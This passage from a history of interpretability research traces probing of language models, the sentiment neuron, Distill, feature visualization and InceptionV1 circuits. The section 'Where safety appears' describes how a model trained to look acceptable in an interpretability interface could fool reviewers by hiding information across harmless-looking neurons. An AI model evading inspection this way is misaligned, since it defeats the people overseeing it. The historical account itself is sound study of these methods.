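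With averaged word vectors, the probe could tell which of two words came first in a sentence 70% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. This was strange because averaging destroys word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. Adi and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned that some English words tend to come before others. When they removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two word vectors alone, its accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points, so most of it had come from patterns in English word order. Accuracy with the LSTM vectors, which reached 91% at their largest size, fell much more in the same test, which showed that those vectors did contain the order.

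This control is the most valuable part of the paper, because without it the 70% result would have looked like a discovery about sentence averages. Adi and colleagues also used their findings to recommend averages of moderate size for applications that depend on which words are present.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. They then trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty on the total size of the probe's weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. One unit stood out among those with weights remaining.

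A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe with access to all 4,096 units. The unit therefore held nearly all of the sentiment information that the probe could find. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the full probe scored 91.8%, beating the previous best of 90.2%. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) emphasizes that the probe could also match earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples.

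The team then fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the accuracy because it shows that the unit affects what the network writes.

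Szegedy's team found in 2013 that random directions in an image network seemed as meaningful as single neurons, so it is odd that sentiment ended up in one unit. Radford and colleagues called the reason an open question. They suggested that sentiment greatly helps in predicting a review's text, and that an LSTM may favour single units because its gates act on each cell separately. The unit's usefulness also had limits, and *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later study of it, urges caution about reading features from individual neurons and about relying on them in practice.

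The paper was about learning good representations from unlabelled text, with the obvious benefit of improving classifiers. Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* quotes OpenAI as saying "we were very surprised" to find an interpretable feature. The team followed up this accidental finding, saying they "were curious" whether holding the unit at a fixed value would change the text the model generated.

### Syntax trees and the layers of BERT

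By 2019 most of this research had moved to transformers, networks that process all the words of a text together. Each layer produces a vector for every word, drawing on the vectors of the other words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words and quickly outperformed earlier systems on many language tasks. Researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned grammar.

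Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree of links between words. In "The dogs near the gate bark", the verb "bark" links directly to "dogs", although three words stand between them. Its neighbour "gate" is two links away, by way of "dogs". In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford looked for such trees in the geometry of BERT's vectors. Their structural probe calculates a squared distance between words i and j,

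d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where h_i and h_j are the two words' vectors and B is a matrix that maps them into another space, usually a smaller one. Hewitt and Manning adjusted B until the squared distances came as close as possible to the number of links between each pair of words in sentences that already had trees.

The squaring matters because each link can have its own perpendicular direction, so squared distances add up along a path as links do. If B places "dogs" at (0, 0), "bark" at (1, 0) and "gate" at (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from "dogs" to each of the other two words and 2 from "bark" to "gate", as in the tree. The ordinary distance from "bark" to "gate" would be 1.41.

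For new sentences, Hewitt and Manning linked the words that lay closest together and compared the result with the linguists' trees. With BERT's vectors, they recovered just over 80% of the links. Word vectors passed only through an untrained network gave about 60%. Much of the score therefore doesn't depend on learned syntax, though a good part does.

Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick asked where in BERT different kinds of linguistic information become available. In older language software, one program labelled the parts of speech, the next worked out the sentence structure, and later ones determined who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same person. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each kind of information. The first probe used only BERT's input vectors, and each later probe added one more layer. They calculated the average layer at which the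 score improved, giving more weight to larger improvements. If layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 3 and layer 3 adds 1, the average is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 1.5.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the average fell between layers 3 and 4 for parts of speech and between layers 9 and 10 for phrases that refer to the same thing. Sentence structure and semantic roles (who did what to whom) came in between, much as in the older software. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that many early probing papers found local features in the lower layers, as researchers had in image networks. BERT's order holds only on average, and in individual sentences the model sometimes determined part of the meaning first and then changed its grammatical analysis.

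### What a high score proves

In the word-order experiment, the probe scored well because it had learned the task itself. A linear probe can also do this, though less easily than a larger network. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, badly designed experiments even seemed to show more information in random vectors than in trained ones.

Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in 2019. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always have label 17 and "run" label 4. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

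selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried it on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with parts of speech as the real task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both scored about 97%. But on the random labels, the linear probe scored about 71% and the hidden-layer probe about 93%, so their selectivity was about 26 and under 5 percentage points, respectively. The hidden-layer probe could have scored well on the real task by memorizing words, so its 97% is poor evidence about ELMo.

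Selectivity could change which layer looked better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but about 5 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better. Low selectivity means that the probe could have performed well without the information, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

A selective probe may still find information that the network never uses. In the edge detector, for example, our probe easily found the brighter side, but the output neuron adds the two activations together, so its output doesn't depend on which side is brighter. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probing accuracy does not entail task relevance, because its experiments found linguistic properties in networks whose task did not require them.

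Finding out what a network uses requires changing something and observing the effect, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment neuron. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a systematic version in 2020, called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. Then they ran the rest of the network on the altered activations. In the edge detector, the probe relies on the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction turns both (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7) into (0.35, 0.35). No probe can then tell which side was brighter, but the output is still 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7, so it does not depend on that information.

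When Elazar's team did this to BERT, removing information about parts of speech harmed its ability to fill in words far more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end did almost no harm, although ordinary probes could detect it. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much BERT depended on the property. Unlike ordinary probing, the method tests whether a network uses a property, but it has weaknesses. The removed directions may also carry other information, and a network may store a property in a form that linear probes can't detect.

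### A field within computational linguistics

Most people who did this work on language were computational linguists. They published at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences and related venues, and many had trouble finding an audience at first. Machine learning research then focused largely on images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at one major machine learning conference in 2020 referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference.

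The field still grew quickly. In 2018 the first BlackboxNLP workshop was held for people who analyse language networks, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. By December of that year there was enough work for Belinkov and Glass to survey it in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability and analysis a track at its main conference. The safety-minded researchers who later clashed with this community over credit and methods turned to language models only after this.

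Researchers drew their questions from linguistics and engineering. The linguistic questions concerned syntax trees, tense, word order, and an old argument about how much grammar a learner can pick up from examples alone. The engineering questions were about how to choose between sentence vectors, find dead layers and design better networks. Curiosity is evident in both kinds of work, most openly in Alain and Bengio's puzzle about information and Radford's experiments with the sentiment unit, but few of these researchers gave it as their only reason.

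None of the papers by Karpathy, Alain, Adi and Radford and their co-authors mentions risks from advanced AI. Karpathy's refers to "concerns" about the lack of interpretability, but in the same sentence as the difficulty of designing better networks. The omission is most striking in the sentiment paper, because it came from OpenAI, which was founded with the public aim of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Its stated reasons are the ones above. The 2019 studies of ELMo and BERT were also framed in terms of linguistic structure and sound measurement.

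The researchers who developed probes were trying to find out things like whether a network distinguished subjects from objects. Probes eventually became tools for monitoring AI systems for signs of deception, and later accounts sometimes attribute a safety motive to the early work too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the linguists and the mechanistic interpretability researchers as two communities "united by the same goal: AI safety", and cites Saphra and Wiegreffe for it. But Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the safety motive to the newer, mechanistic community, which set itself apart from the linguists.

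## Feature visualization and the journal Distill, 2016 to 2019

While computational linguists were building probes, Chris Olah and a few colleagues at Google went back to making pictures of neurons. DeepDream had made such pictures famous, but they were still too noisy for anyone to learn much about a network from them. Olah's group published its main improvements in Distill, an online journal he had helped found because he thought researchers got too little credit for explaining things.

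### A journal for explanations

Olah and Shan Carter, a software engineer at Google, launched Distill in March 2017 with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Their announcement, *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), argued that notations, analogies and pictures are central to science. Two days later they published *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), whose title adapts "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time at first and cause trouble later. Research debt is the explaining that researchers have left undone, including for results that were badly explained and ideas that nobody has fully thought through.

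Olah and Carter used a formula to describe the effort of keeping up with a field. If N people all try to follow one another's work, each person's effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one other person's. Suppose there are 100 people, explaining takes 20 hours, and understanding each colleague takes 2. Each person then spends 220 hours. If everyone spent another 20 hours explaining, and this halved the time needed to understand each colleague, each person's total would fall to 140 hours. But a single author has little reason to start, because the readers get the benefit.

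According to Olah and Carter, many researchers would enjoy this work but couldn't build a career on it because others didn't regard it as a real contribution. Distill complained on its website that researchers often had to wrap unusual work in "proxy papers" to get credit. To make interactive web articles count as papers, the journal offered peer review, a listing in Google Scholar and a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholars use in citations. Its interpretability articles also stated who had done what, so the people who built the diagrams got credit too. Because Olah was an editor, other researchers handled the review of his own articles, and some reviewers gave their names. Guillaume Alain, who had introduced the term "probe", reviewed one article, and David Bau reviewed another.

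Olah mostly stopped writing his own blog to work on Distill, even though he said people had read the blog's articles more than two million times (colah, 2017).

The founders also set up a prize for clear explanations, with $125,000 from DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google. Open Philanthropy, which was concerned with advanced AI, gave $25,000 of this. Its grant record, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, lists the grant under "Navigating Transformative AI", although the money was for clear explanations of machine learning in general. The journal also covered machine learning in general. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* and *Distill 2018* list eight articles for its first two years, and fewer than half are about the inside of trained networks. One of the others explains momentum, a way to speed up gradient descent.

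### Why the pictures came out as noise

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) worked with GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2014. When they adjusted an image's pixels solely to raise a neuron's activation, they got an image dominated by fine, repetitive patterns that don't occur in photographs. These patterns seemed closely related to the invisible changes that Szegedy's team had used to fool image classifiers. Olah and his co-authors didn't fully understand why the patterns formed, but thought that pooling and filters that skip positions as they move across the image were an important cause.

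Suppose a filter covers three pixels in a row and moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are 1 and the gradient reaching every filter position is 1, the gradient is 2 for pixels 3 and 5 and 1 for the pixels between them. Each optimization step therefore brightens every other pixel twice as much, whatever the neuron responds to. In two dimensions, the same effect produces a checkerboard-like pattern.

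The simplest remedy is to penalize fine detail. One can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. Both methods reduce noise but also weaken real edges. With a penalty on squared differences, a row of pixels with a sharp edge, such as 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, has a penalty of 0.36. A gradual change, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, has a penalty of only 0.12, so the search tends to soften edges. A filter that blurs similar colours together but preserves edges gives slightly better results.

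Olah's team also altered the image slightly at random before each step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes weaken fine noise, which depends on the exact position of each pixel. If alternate pixels are slightly too bright and slightly too dark, moving the image by one pixel reverses the pattern, and the reversed pattern will probably not activate the neuron. Larger shapes, such as a dog's ear, remain because small changes like these leave them recognizable.

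The team considered its biggest technical contribution to be a change in how the search moves through possible images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, but ordinary gradient steps ignore this. Suppose the gradient for two neighbouring pixels is (3, −1). An ordinary step brightens one and darkens the other, which adds fine contrast. The search can instead adjust a shared brightness s and a difference d, where the pixels are 3s + d and 3s − d. The factor of 3 reflects the fact that shared brightness varies more than the difference does. The gradient is then 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 for s and 3 + 1 = 4 for d. A step along this gradient changes the pixels by 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 and 3 × 6 − 4 = 14, times the step size, so both get brighter and the activation still rises.

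Olah and his co-authors built the whole image from waves, from broad to fine, scaled to have equal energy. They also separated the colours, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Researchers call the resulting coordinates a decorrelated space. The pictures developed faster, contained less fine noise and looked much better to the team. The change of coordinates doesn't affect which images activate the neuron most, but it can affect which of them the search finds. The team couldn't tell whether the method only sped up the search or also led to different pictures.

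A clean picture can still mislead. The edge detector from the earlier sections responds to two opposite edges, but each run of activation maximization finds only one. *Feature Visualization* dealt with this by making several pictures at once and rewarding differences between them. For each picture, the team multiplied the activations of every pair of filters at each position and added up the results over all positions. This gives a table of numbers G, which researchers had already used to describe artistic style. The diversity term is

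C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

where a and b stand for different pictures. With two copies of the same edge, the similarity is 1 and C is −2, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. With the two opposite edges, neuron A is active in one picture and neuron B in the other, so C is 0. The pair of opposite edges therefore gets the better score.

For one GoogLeNet neuron, a single picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the more varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur. Because the diversity term could also introduce irrelevant details, the team needed to check this against photographs from the dataset. The photographs broadly confirmed it, and one was of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. For another neuron, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The team took such cases as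 a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

### Counting interpretable neurons

Szegedy's team had judged by eye that random directions in activation space were as meaningful as single neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that kind of judgement with a score. They combined several image collections into one called Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels marked exactly which pixels they applied to.

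The team ran these images through a network and marked the places where a unit (one filter) had its strongest 0.5% of activations. They enlarged this map to the size of the image and compared it with the pixels for each label. The score, called intersection over union, is

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

If the unit's area covers 1,000 pixels and dogs cover 3,000, with 400 in common, the score is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. That is a low threshold, since two areas of 1,000 pixels pass it with only 80 pixels in common. But the ranking of networks stayed the same when they tried other thresholds.

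They then took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, which had 256 units, and rotated its activation space at random. A rotation mixes the units without losing information. For example, rotating a cat unit and a car unit by 45 degrees gives one new unit equal to 0.71 × (cat + car), which responds to both. If the next layer first reverses the rotation, the network gives the same answers as before. But the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

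This is strong evidence that the original units were special, because both versions contained the same information and were tested the same way. It is also better evidence than Szegedy's rows of images, because it covers every unit in the layer and doesn't depend on someone finding a theme. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors reported that random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than single neurons.

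But the score doesn't count a unit that responds to something without a label in Broden, even if the unit's meaning is clear to a person. When human raters checked units they had already found interpretable, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and only 37% in its first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues framed this work as a question about representation, asking whether training spontaneously separates the factors in a scene or whether the apparent meanings are "a chimera". Their funders included the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and several companies. The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also credits the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency.

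### Saliency maps and the edge detector

Researchers still usually explained an image classifier's answer with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. They had proposed many versions since Simonyan's in 2013, and often judged them by how convincing they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

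One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains a classifier's decisions should change a great deal in both tests. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't explain anything about the connection between a scan and its diagnosis.

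Guided backpropagation, a popular method related to Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, failed the test. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked a lot like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use a network. The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the image, and their maps could mislead viewers. In a drawing of a digit on a black background, most pixels are 0. If four pixels are 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and the gradient is a random (0.5, −0.3, 0.7, −0.6), the product is (0, −0.27, 0.56, 0). The digit appears in the map although the gradient is meaningless. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps numerically, including their signs, the resemblance to the original map disappeared almost as soon as they randomized the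 top layers.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. Passing is a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A map may change with the weights and still explain the decision poorly.

### From single neurons to a map of a layer

In "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors also objected that a single pixel in a saliency map means little by itself, and that a map usually explains only one category at a time. They wanted to ask whether a floppy ear, rather than a particular pixel, had mattered for the answer "Labrador retriever".

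"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) listed the strongest activations at each position in a hidden layer of GoogLeNet as the network processed a photograph. It showed each neuron's feature visualization beside its activation, so readers saw a picture of a floppy ear instead of an index number. The paper called this a semantic dictionary. It estimated how much a neuron contributed to an answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's score. If the ear neuron's activation is 2 and each further unit would raise the Labrador score by 0.3, its contribution is about 0.6.

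A layer has tens of thousands of such activations, too many to look at, so the team grouped those that rise and fall together. Suppose the ear neuron and a fur neuron have activations of (2, 1) at one position, (4, 2) at another and (0, 0) at a third. A single group with the pattern (2, 1) describes all three positions, with strengths of 1, 2 and 0. Real groups fit only approximately, and the team had to calculate new ones for every photograph.

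*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presented an overview of a network that didn't depend on one photograph. The team ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They used dimensionality reduction to arrange the vectors on a flat map, divided the map into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each cell, they then made a picture that would produce roughly that average and labelled it with the category the cell supported most. In the atlas of one middle layer, animal heads appeared in one corner, with fur, legs and then sand and water below them.

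Researchers could also use the atlas to compare two categories. Among the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues predicted that a baseball would make the network mistake a whale for a shark. When they pasted a small one into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger one it changed to "baseball".

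The researchers tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images, and changed the network's answer to the intended category about two times in five. When they chose the best corner and size, they succeeded about half the time. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working just by covering up the original object. Computer-optimized patches work far more reliably. Because the team picked promising comparisons by hand, the results don't show how often an atlas leads to a correct prediction. But the researchers used the pictures to predict a mistake and then observed it, which is a harder test than finding the pictures convincing.

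The atlas shows only activations that occur in the chosen photographs. It doesn't show how features combine, and its appearance depends on the grid and the settings of the reduction program. Carter and colleagues also admitted that researchers couldn't yet use it to improve their models, because atlases of two slightly different models were hard to compare.

### Where safety appears

*Feature Visualization* begins with a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks, but it doesn't explain why and never discusses AI safety. The Google Research blog post that presented the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), opens with the question "Have you ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks?"

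Four months later, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" opened with several reasons for explaining a network's decisions: confidence in how it will behave in the real world, the detection of bias, and "scientific curiosity". The main safety passage comes much later, in a paragraph on how people might use interpretability interfaces to change a network. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote that it is often hard to specify what a model should do, and that training it on people's judgements of its behaviour is a promising approach. But those people may not notice if the model discriminates subtly, or if it makes decisions in a way that causes harm only in situations that never come up in training. If they could also judge how the model reached its decisions, they might be able to train it to make the right decisions "for the right reasons".

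They warned in brackets that training a model to look good in the interface might lead to "the model fooling us". Suppose reviewers of a lending model object whenever the interface shows a neuron that responds to the applicant's neighbourhood. Gradient descent could satisfy them by making the model ignore the neighbourhood, but it could also spread the same information over many neurons whose pictures look harmless, leaving the model's decisions unchanged.

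The paragraph is about 320 words long, roughly 6% of the article, and part of it is about art and ordinary bias. Two shorter remarks follow near the end. The first is that trust in the interfaces matters where the stakes are high, "as in safety and fairness". The second, in the last sentence, is a hope that interpretability will help people oversee AI and build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". The rest of the article is about methods and interface design.

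In the acknowledgements, the team thanked six people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. They included Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written a 2017 paper on training with human feedback that the article cites, and Daniel Dewey, who had investigated the Distill prize grant for Open Philanthropy. So by March 2018 Olah's group was discussing safety with people who worked on it, and the acknowledgements are better evidence of this than anyone's later memory. But safety doesn't explain where the methods came from. According to the article's account of contributions, the work began with demonstrations that Alexander Mordvintsev built in 2015 and Olah developed further in early 2017.

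In 2019 Carter and colleagues, again including Olah, wrote that a better understanding of hidden layers could reveal places where a model "isn't doing what we want", but they didn't mention AI safety. They devoted more space to creative uses, such as a search tool for large image collections or a paint program in which an artist could dip a brush into a "tree" activation and paint with it.

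## Reverse engineering an image classifier, 2018 to 2021

Feature visualization and activation atlases showed what the inner parts of a network respond to, but not how the weights produce those responses. Chris Olah began studying the weights in 2018. He moved from Google to OpenAI, where he led the interpretability group, the Clarity team, with Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert and others.

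The team concentrated on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the image classifier that Olah and his colleagues had already used for their pictures. It has about 10,000 neurons, counting each filter once regardless of how many image positions it covers, so a small group could just about hope to go through them one by one. The team published its results in Distill between March 2020 and April 2021 as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with a chat channel open to anyone who wanted to take part.

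### Three claims about features and circuits

The thread opened with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activation space, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect the features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
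3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and modeled them on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. The team thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong too.

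Their evidence about features came from three kinds of neuron in InceptionV1, which respond to curves, dogs' heads and changes in the amount of detail. The last kind responds when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. The team hadn't expected these "high-low frequency detectors" and found them confusing at first, so they weren't only finding things they had already thought of. Olah later told 80,000 Hours that he had never heard anyone predict them.

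Three examples are too few to show what most neurons are like. Olah estimated in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The claim about features therefore had good support in those layers but was still a conjecture for most of the network.

To support the claim about circuits, the team examined the weights between neurons it thought it understood. It had much less evidence that the same features and circuits form across networks. It had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet and several other image networks, including some trained to recognize places instead of the ImageNet categories, but it called this evidence "anecdotal". Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations rose and fell together,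 but neurons that detect different features could also do this, for example if one responded to fur and the other to a dog's whole body.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The most thorough study in the thread, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. The team chose these neurons because they were only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted. Artificial curves were also easy to draw, and the neurons were close enough to the input for the team to trace every connection back to the pixels.

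Feature visualization of these neurons always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded differences between the pictures. Many of the real photographs that activated one neuron most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the neuron, and made pictures of the features that had contributed most. These pictures contained the curves in the photographs.

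Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly they had activated the neuron. He labelled them as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images or curves facing another way. The patches that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves, but strong activations were very rare. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and many of the patches that activated it weakly didn't look like curves to him.

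It wasn't obvious how much the weak cases mattered, so the team weighted each case by its activation. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 for 9% of images, 300 for 1%, and zero for the rest. The strong activations make up a tenth of the cases in which the neuron is active, but they contribute 3.0 of its average activation of 3.9. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real neuron's activity.

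That leaves almost half for patches that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves. The team blamed labelling errors and noise. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and the pictures of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves in many patches where he hadn't noticed any. The explanation is reasonable, but the pictures aren't an independent check on it, because they came from the same network being studied.

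Experiments with controlled images gave clearer results. As the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector became less active and the next became more active. Simple drawings of curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Drawings of angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded off the corner. Some tiny changes to a drawing changed the activation dramatically, so the detectors were less robust than a person would be.

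### Reading the weights and writing new ones

These tests did not show how the network detects a curve, so the team looked at the previous layer, which contains simpler detectors for lines and small curves. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each of these detectors to each of the ten neurons. When a small-curve detector and one of the ten neurons preferred the same orientation, the positive weights formed the shape of the curve. When they preferred opposite orientations, the weights in those positions were negative.

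In a simplified example, a neuron receives input from only three positions along an arch. At each position, a detector for small arches has a weight of 1 and a detector for small bowls (upside-down arches) has a weight of −1. If a photograph contains a large arch, the small-arch detector might have an activation of 0.8 at each position, for a total of 2.4. In a photograph of ripples, both detectors might have activations of 0.8 everywhere, and the total would be 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The negative weights keep the neuron from responding to a texture that contains curves of every kind.

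In the next layer, neurons that respond to circles, spirals and rounded solid shapes use the curve detectors as one would expect. But Olah and colleagues also found many smaller weights they couldn't explain. And because InceptionV1 calculates some of its layers in two steps, the grids combined two sets of weights and left out the rule between them that sets negative values to zero.

The team then tried to build the curve detectors from scratch. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, following their own account of how lines combine into small curves and small curves into larger ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) calls the result an "artificial artificial neural network". On drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, its activations were close to those of the original neurons. It handled variations in colour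 and texture less well. Olah said in 2021 that such hand-written weights could even replace the part of the original network they imitated. This was the circuit of about 50,000 parameters mentioned in the first section.

This is the strongest evidence in the thread, because someone who badly misunderstood how lines and curves combine would be unlikely to write thousands of weights that work. But it proves only that the team's method is one way to detect curves. To show that InceptionV1 uses the same method, the researchers still had to rely on reading the original weights, including the small ones they didn't understand.

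### The dog-head circuit

ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog among its categories, so InceptionV1 contains many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. One circuit spans four layers and detects dogs' heads facing either way. It has one path for heads facing left and a mirror-image path for heads facing right. At each step, activity in either path reduces activity in the other through negative weights. At the end, neurons that take input from both paths respond to a head facing in either direction.

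Suppose a left-facing head gives the left-facing path a value of 0.9 and the right-facing path a value of 0.3. If each path subtracts the other's value and sets negative results to zero, the results are 0.6 and 0, which the final neuron adds to get 0.6. A head facing the other way gives the same total. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that gives both paths a value of 0.6 produces zero in each path and in the final neuron. If the network simply added the original values, the total would be 1.2 in all three cases, so it wouldn't distinguish a head from a jumble.

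The two-pixel edge detector from the first section works the same way, but its inputs are pixels instead of dog features. In the real circuit, the inhibition is only partial, and some connections bypass the two paths. Still, Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent had produced this arrangement when it could have produced a detector of jumbled dog parts. Position also mattered, since neurons that respond to a head attached to a neck have positive weights for the head only on the correct side.

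If this account is right, removing the path for one direction should make the network worse at recognizing animals facing that way. Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is a better test of the account than whether the diagram looks plausible, because the result could have contradicted the account. The team promised a detailed article on the circuit, but the thread ended without one.

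### Neurons with several meanings

The team's method requires naming the neurons at both ends of a weight, so it fails when a neuron has several unrelated meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its varied pictures had already puzzled Olah and his co-authors in 2017. They checked whether it was responding to something cats and cars have in common, such as a shape, but the pictures contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

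Researchers can describe each meaning of such a polysemantic neuron, but they can't easily interpret its weights. If it has a positive weight to a neuron that responds to both tyres and kittens, that weight might help to detect cars, cats, or both. The weight also connects cats to tyres, which is probably an unwanted side effect. If each neuron had five meanings, a single weight would represent 25 connections.

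Olah and colleagues found a case that suggests a network can mix unrelated features even after it has separated them. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects only cars, by combining wheels at the bottom of a patch with windows at the top. The next layer spreads this feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They took this as a case of superposition, which works here because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

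"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) called polysemantic neurons a major challenge and offered no solution. It expressed hope that researchers might "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with a neuron for each feature, or train networks that didn't mix features.

### The Spider-Man neuron

In March 2021 Goh and his colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of a newer kind of model called CLIP. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match images with their captions instead of sorting them into fixed categories. Its early layers contained many of the features the team knew from InceptionV1, but some neurons near the end responded to a subject in almost any form. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of his written name. Another responded to the colour yellow, the word "yellow" and the words "banana" and "lemon".

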